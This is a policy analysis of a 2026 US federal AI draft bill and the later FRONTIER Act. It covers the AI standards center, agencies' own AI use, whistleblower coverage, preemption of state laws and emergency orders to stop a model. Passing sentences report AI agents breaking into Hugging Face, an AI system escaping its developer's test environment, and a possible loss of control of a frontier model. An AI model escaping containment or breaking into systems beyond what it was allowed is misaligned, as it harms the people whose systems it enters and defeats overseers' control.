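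The researchers would also consider whether some workers should get preliminary approval before a full decision. That could lead to a safer design, in which the department lets AI grant preliminary approval in clear cases and sends every other petition to a caseworker. The AI's errors would then mostly cost the government money, and no one would lose aid because of software alone.

OMB's rules for high-impact AI would probably apply to such a system, but section 255 does not mention them, so the study could omit them. Congress would also have to create the aid program before the department had any petitions to decide.

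Section 252 would require the Labor Department to publish employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations and compare them with one or more benchmark forecasts. The benchmark could come from a language model or from a simple projection of past trends. The department would have to publish scores for both within 120 days after the actual employment figures came out. If it had used a language model, the scores would show whether the model's forecasts were more accurate than the department's. The draft does not require a similar test for AI that helps decide who gets a benefit.

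### Clauses that would bind agencies

Section 432 has the most detailed binding rules. It covers "temporary fellows," a term that includes contractors, consultants and anyone else who works for an agency without being a federal employee. Before a fellow did AI work under the draft, both the fellow and the agency head would have to certify that the work did not include an inherently governmental function, meaning one that only government officials may perform. For example, a contractor could help the center check an auditing firm's methods but could not decide whether the firm got a license.

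The agency would have 30 days to send each certification to OMB and to committees in Congress. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, would audit its use of these workers every year and identify who was paying each of them. This could reveal a conflict of interest, such as an AI company paying the salary of someone who helps the center oversee that company. But section 432 has no penalty, and it applies only to work under the draft, so a contractor building a benefits system under another law would not need a certification.

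Section 301 comes closest to regulating how an agency uses AI. Under the 2015 law on cyber threats, DHS runs a process for receiving threat information from companies and passing it to other agencies. That process must follow the policies and guidelines issued under the law, and the draft would add that this applies even if the process uses AI. This would be a useful clarification, but it would affect only one process and create no new safeguards.

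Section 421, on the data used to build AI, would direct the White House science office to choose 20 priority datasets from federally funded research. An agency that created or improved a dataset under the section would have to add it to its data inventory, and the officials in charge would have to follow privacy law. The section also contains instructions for agencies on sharing data "in accordance with" Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, which Trump had already revoked.

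Under Section 423, federal employees could apply for access to the national pool of computing power and data if they needed it for their agency's mission. The pool's managers would have to set safety and security requirements for AI systems developed with it, and a process for auditing the research. An agency could avoid these requirements by building its system without the pool.

### The studies of speech and security

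Section 141 would have the commerce secretary study "jawboning," or government pressure on AI platforms over lawful speech. The draft defines the term broadly to include any official or unofficial effort to "influence" a company to restrict, promote or alter its lawful content, even without a threat. Read literally, this could cover an agency asking a vendor to change how a model answers political questions. The study might therefore have to consider OMB's memorandum on unbiased language models, because the government can influence what models say through its purchases.

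The study would also examine agencies' "transparency, accountability, and documentation practices" in their dealings with AI platforms. Within a year of enactment, the secretary would have to submit a report recommending legislation that gives people a remedy against censorship by agencies, including possible rules on recordkeeping.

Assigning the study to the commerce secretary is a weakness, because the secretary would be studying a department he or she runs. That department houses the center, which works closely with AI companies and has judged models partly by the political narratives they repeat. GAO would be more independent, and the draft already assigns it five other studies.

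One of these is section 321, on the security of model weights and open-source software. GAO would have a year to examine whether the protections for "highly capable" models are good enough to prevent theft, and whether the people who maintain open-source software have enough resources. Agencies use both such models and open-source software, so the findings could help them. But GAO would not have to check the security of agencies' own AI systems, and its recommendations would be for Congress. Data centers are also in the section's title but not in its list of required contents.

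GAO might struggle to get the evidence because AI companies hold most of the relevant information about model weights. Section 321 gives GAO no right to inspect those companies, so it would depend largely on their cooperation and on what agencies already knew.

### The exclusion for lawful federal activity

The safety rules for AI developers would cover little of the danger from the government's own use of their models. Section 101 defines the catastrophic risks that large developers must manage, then excludes any risk "from lawful activity of the Federal Government."

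Suppose the Defense Department used a frontier model to carry out cyberattacks with little human oversight, and an attack could disable a hospital's power supply and kill more than 50 patients. If the operation was lawful, the developer's safety framework would not have to address that risk, and its auditor would not have to assess it. The draft does not specify who would decide whether the operation was lawful. The developer might have to rely on the department's assurance, especially if the operation was classified.

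The exclusion could also distort how auditors weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. The draft excludes the risks of lawful federal activity but not the benefits. A company could count the model's value to national defense as a benefit while the auditor ignored the danger from the same military use.

There are reasons for some kind of exclusion, since a private auditor is poorly placed to judge a military operation and the developer may not know what the government is doing with its model. But the draft does not assign anyone else to assess these risks. The center could study them under its general research duties, and agencies could ask it for advice, but the draft requires neither. OMB's minimum practices do not apply to national security systems either, which leaves the assessment mostly to the agencies that want to use the models.

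Despite the exclusion, a developer that discovered it had lost control of its frontier model would still have to report this, even if an agency had been using the model, because the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not depend on catastrophic risk. The agency would have no duty to tell the developer or the center, so the developer might never find out about a loss of control on a classified network.

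### Whether federal whistleblowers would be protected

Section 113 would protect workers who report violations of federal law on AI. It applies to employers throughout the economy, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists it among the draft's requirements for frontier AI companies. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could usually sue if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. Unlike the rules on developers, this section has no expiry date.

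Section 113 probably would not cover federal employees. The draft defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce and takes the meaning of "person" from the opening section of the U.S. Code. That definition includes companies and individuals but does not mention the government. Courts usually presume that "person" excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. They also require clear consent from Congress before anyone can sue the government for money, and section 113 does not clearly give that consent.

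Section 113 also protects disclosures described in the civil service law on federal whistleblowers, which might suggest that Congress meant to include federal staff. But the drafters could have borrowed that law's list of disclosures just to protect more kinds of complaints by private workers. Federal employees generally already have whistleblower protection under the civil service law, though they would probably not get section 113's double back pay.

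Contractors' employees, who build much of the government's AI, are the most likely to gain from section 113. Suppose one of them told Congress that an agency was using a high-impact system without the impact assessment OMB requires, and the contractor fired her. Section 113 would apply to the contractor, but she might still have to show that she had reported a violation of "federal law" or related regulations, and the contractor could argue that an OMB memorandum is neither. She might instead rely on the civil service law's wider list, which includes gross mismanagement and serious dangers to public health or safety. Congress could settle whether section 113 covers federal agencies by naming them as employers, and whether it covers OMB's AI requirements by adding them to the definition of a violation.

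## What happened to the two parts after June 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither part of the draft. In July the sponsors moved the rules for AI developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which gives the center no role and orders no study of how agencies use AI. Other bills would still codify the center or order the GAO report, but they will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

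### The trade between Washington and the states

Under the draft, developers of the largest models would accept federal audits, public disclosure and incident reports. In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This pause on state laws got more attention than the standards center did. GovTech, for example, put it in the headline of *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

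A company that offers the same model in every state has a reason to want one set of rules. States would lose laws they had already passed. DLA Piper thought the bar could apply to several state laws that put duties on developers, including three written specifically for frontier developers.

For anyone who valued those state laws, the merit of the trade depended on the center. The framework and audit duties would start only in the second of the three years. If Congress gave the center little money, or the commerce secretary moved slowly, the states would have given up working laws and received very little in return.

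The draft was also a single text, so a member who wanted to codify the center and keep the state laws could not support both. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft outright, although the center has had backers in both parties since 2024. Roll Call reported that an AI safety group thought the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI."

OpenAI had proposed much the same trade two days before the draft came out. Its blueprint called for a stronger CAISI and for "reverse federalism," according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress would first write recent and pending state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) into federal law, and then preempt the states. This would partly answer the objection about lost protections, because the states' rules would continue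 under federal authority, but states could not add to them later. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, the company asked California to strengthen its law, a step that OpenAI's plan might have prevented.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act with all five members who had joined him on the draft. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the draft. Erin Houchin pointed to news that week of an AI system escaping its developer's test environment. Suhas Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass this Congress.

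That last aim helps explain the bill's size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has 74 pages, against 269 for the draft, and leaves out schools, workers and data centers. It also differs from the draft on most of the points that concern the center and federal agencies:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main supervisor | The center's director | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
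| The center | Established by law, with 27 duties | Not mentioned |
| Money | $100 million a year authorized for three years, plus broad fees | No sum authorized; one narrow fee |
| Special hiring power | Yes | No |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the commerce secretary |
| Expiry | Three years after enactment | None |
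| State laws | Three-year bar on laws regulating model development | Permanent bar, on fewer subjects |
| GAO | One report on AI innovation and federal adoption | Yearly reports on the market for auditors |

### A new office in place of the center

The bill first mentions the under secretary for AI security in its definitions, where a single sentence creates the post. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, with no deadline or required qualifications. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries.

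The new official would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations, covering the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. Each set would require a published proposal and a public comment period. In the same 180 days, the official would have to open confidential channels for reporting incidents and catastrophic risks. If the secretary took three months to choose the official, only about three months would remain for this work.

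The essay predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" because the draft's funding and hiring powers are missing. It also says the existing center would be unlikely to do much better after losing its director, Chris Fall, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

The missing hiring power is probably the more serious gap, because Congress can fund an office without first authorizing a sum, as it has done with the center for years. Without that power, the under secretary would have to recruit specialists under ordinary federal hiring and pay rules, which the draft would have waived. The under secretary also could not use fees to pay for licensing auditors or reviewing incident reports, because the bill limits fees to the cost of large developers' yearly registration.

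Under the bill, the secretary could reduce the delay by giving the new post to the center's director or by lending the under secretary some of the center's staff. But a later secretary could reverse either arrangement, and the center would still have no basis in statute.

The FRONTIER Act leaves out the center, but five weeks earlier Obernolte had introduced H.R. 9363, which would codify it separately. If both bills passed, the center would test models and the under secretary would supervise companies, two roles that the draft combined. The FRONTIER Act also avoids the draft's conflict between confidentiality and enforcement, because it has no voluntary testing program whose secrecy rules could interfere with an audit.

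Neither H.R. 9363 nor the FRONTIER Act sets out how the two offices would work together, because H.R. 9363 predates the proposal for the new post and the FRONTIER Act does not address the center. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, an office with no testing experience would have to decide which auditors' tests were good enough.

### Which companies the bill would cover

The bill keeps the draft's compute threshold but changes the tests of company size. Any company that has trained or begun training a frontier model would have some duties, even if it had no revenue. A company would count as a large frontier developer if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. A new top tier, the very large frontier developer, would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending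 over the same period.

The effect is easiest to see with invented companies, each of which has trained a frontier model:

| Company | Under the draft | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue; $3 billion spent on AI in three years | No duties | Reports on new models and on safety incidents |
| $600 million in revenue last year; $4 billion spent in three years | Safety framework and licensed audits every six months | Safety framework and a yearly audit by a firm that needs no license |
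| $20 billion in revenue last year; $40 billion spent in three years | Safety framework and licensed audits every six months | Safety framework, the yearly audit, and licensed assessments at least every six months |

The bill therefore covers rich start-ups that the draft would have missed, and exempts middle-sized developers from the licensed audits. Franklin said in the announcement that the spending test would keep the rules focused on a "handful of companies." That fairly describes the top tier, but the bottom tier has no spending test.

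Licensed audits would also start later. A very large developer would have a year from the day the under secretary first licensed an auditor able to take a client, so companies would not face a deadline before any auditors existed. The bill also fixes some other faults. A developer could now be fined for refusing an extra audit, and its time to answer an audit report would start on the day it received the report.

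The under secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. This makes little sense given the bill's criteria, which require the under secretary to choose the level that best captures dangerous models and to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold. Anthropic's December disclosure about its training compute made the restriction look worse. The draft would at least have let the center's director recommend a lower threshold to Congress.

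The bill still has drafting errors. Its definitions are numbered, but other passages cite them by letter. For example, the definition of a frontier developer refers to "subsection (l)" when it means the twelfth definition, "frontier model." The list of violations that can lead to fines for very large developers also includes subsection (k), which only lets state attorneys general opt in to receiving reports, and omits subsection (l), on keeping audit records.

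### An order to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, before making a full finding. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must rule by April 10. The provisional order lapses on April 15 unless a final order has replaced it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Courts could hear constitutional claims at any time, but they could not review the evidence until there was a final order. A developer might therefore have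 to keep a model offline for six weeks before a court could review the evidence.

The secretary would need good technical advice to use this power well. The bill requires the secretary to consult the under secretary but does not require the under secretary's agreement. It requires a technical assessment only for a full finding, and only if the secretary has already published relevant methods. The center would be the natural body to prepare the assessment, but the bill does not assign it that work.

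This would also be the only way for any federal agency, or the president, to limit a developer's work because of imminent catastrophic risk. If an agency canceled a contract because it thought a model posed such a risk, the developer could therefore argue that the agency had unlawfully limited its "deployment," which the bill defines as making a model available to others. A court would probably treat purchasing decisions differently, but the bill contains no exception for them. OMB's rule that agencies stop using noncompliant high-impact systems should not be affected, because it rests on other grounds.

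### A permanent bar on fewer state laws

The FRONTIER Act would change both the draft's bar on state laws and the federal rules offered in exchange. Neither would have an end date. The bar would cover disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to it, and incident reports. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children from it, and set rules for the AI that state governments buy.

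The missing funding matters more under the bill because its bar on the states is permanent. Under the draft, states would have regained their powers after three years even if the center had done nothing, but now they would have to persuade Congress to change the law, however little the under secretary had achieved.

It is also unclear which existing state laws would survive. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. According to the LessWrong essay, this is a ban on passing new laws, which would leave laws such as SB 53 in place. But the word "enforce" suggests that the ban also covers existing laws. If so, states could lose their disclosure rules on the day of enactment, a year before large developers would have to publish federal frameworks.

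The part on incident reports covers safety and security incidents involving any "AI model," but the federal duty that would replace it would require developers to report to the under secretary only about frontier models. A state therefore could not impose a new reporting duty for a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations, and federal law would not impose one either.

Meanwhile, California's governor approved two bills on outside checks of AI in September 2026, as Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Under SB 813 the state can certify independent evaluators of AI, and under AB 1405 it will keep a register of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act would restrict only obligations on developers, so a state might still be able to certify evaluators but not to require developers to hire them.

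### The GAO report and agencies' own use of AI

The FRONTIER Act does not include the GAO report on federal adoption. Instead, it would have GAO study the auditors each year, counting the licensed firms, assessing whether they could meet demand, and examining how independent they were from the AI industry. This design is better than that of section 122 of the draft, because GAO would repeat the study and would have to look for weaknesses. But the study would not cover the AI that agencies use.

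The bill also omits the draft's other provisions to help agencies choose and test AI. It keeps the draft's exclusion of lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk.

Committee jurisdiction may again be part of the reason. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. New duties for agencies would probably have added a third committee, and each additional committee can slow a bill.

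### Other ways to pass the two parts

H.R. 9363 is the most direct way to codify the center. The House Science Committee advanced it in June, with much less money for the center than in the draft. It then stalled, like other AI bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 17.

Young and Cantwell's Senate bill, S. 3952, is the only one of these bills that contains both parts. It puts the center in section 101, followed by test facilities, including one for discovering new materials. It also requires nearly the same GAO report as the draft. Passing it would revive both parts without the audits or the bar on state laws, but it would not improve the GAO report.

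The annual defense authorization act is a more promising route than any stand-alone bill. Kraus found in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been in that act. Provisions in the act need not be about defense. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which the draft would amend, as part of the defense act for fiscal 2021, and the 2022 law requiring agencies' AI inventories was also part of a defense act.

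*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the National Defense Authorization Act as one of the few bills Congress treats as essential every year. It counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 version. Many aimed to speed up adoption, but others required the Defense Department to write standards and policies for its own AI, and one created a steering committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating it. Congress has therefore been willing to put binding rules on one department's use of AI while leaving civilian agencies mostly to OMB.

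The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing that text with the one approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee. Negotiators who combine two such versions can add unrelated measures if leaders in both chambers agree. Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

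H.R. 9363 would fit into a defense act more easily than the FRONTIER Act because it concerns one existing office and a committee has already approved it. The FRONTIER Act would add a permanent bar on state laws and a power to shut down models to a bill that passed the House by four votes.

An appropriations act could also help the center in a more limited way, by raising its budget to the amount the administration requested or by attaching conditions such as publishing test results. Those terms would normally last a year. Fiscal 2027 funding was still unsettled, so Congress had the chance to do this.

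### Where the bills stood in early December

The FRONTIER Act had made little visible progress by early September, when LegiScan listed only its introduction and its referral to the two committees, both on July 23. Public alarm about AI was greater that month than in any month before it, yet Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues.

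The White House preferred a voluntary approach. Trump promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. On September 29, he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. The companies agreed to internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord resembles part of the FRONTIER Act without the act's legal penalties, and opponents of the bill can cite it to argue that Congress can wait.

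A new House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, took the other side on November 19, after the midterm elections. It began with 26 members, seven of them Republicans, as Wheatley reported in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (2026). Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran lead the caucus. They plan to propose and endorse bills, and to bring together developers, outside experts and officials to brief members after major incidents.

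Whitesides told Politico that he wanted the caucus to help bring effective bills to the House floor, where the summer's bills had stalled. He has a direct connection to the center because the Science Committee added his amendment to H.R. 9363. But a caucus has no formal power to schedule votes, and this one includes about 6% of House members. It started six weeks before the end of the current Congress, so its first real opportunity will probably come in the next one.

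Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end generally lapses, even if a committee or one whole chamber has approved it. The 2024 bills on the center lapsed this way, and the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9363 and S. 3952 would do so on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors could reintroduce the same texts the next day, but each would get a new number and restart the committee process. The June draft has no such deadline because it was never a bill, and any member of the new Congress could introduce it.

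Whoever reintroduces a bill on the center will have to update it. The 2026 texts all use the name CAISI, which the administration replaced in the fall. They also predate reports that the White House was taking more control of the center's staff. A new version could protect the center's findings from political changes.
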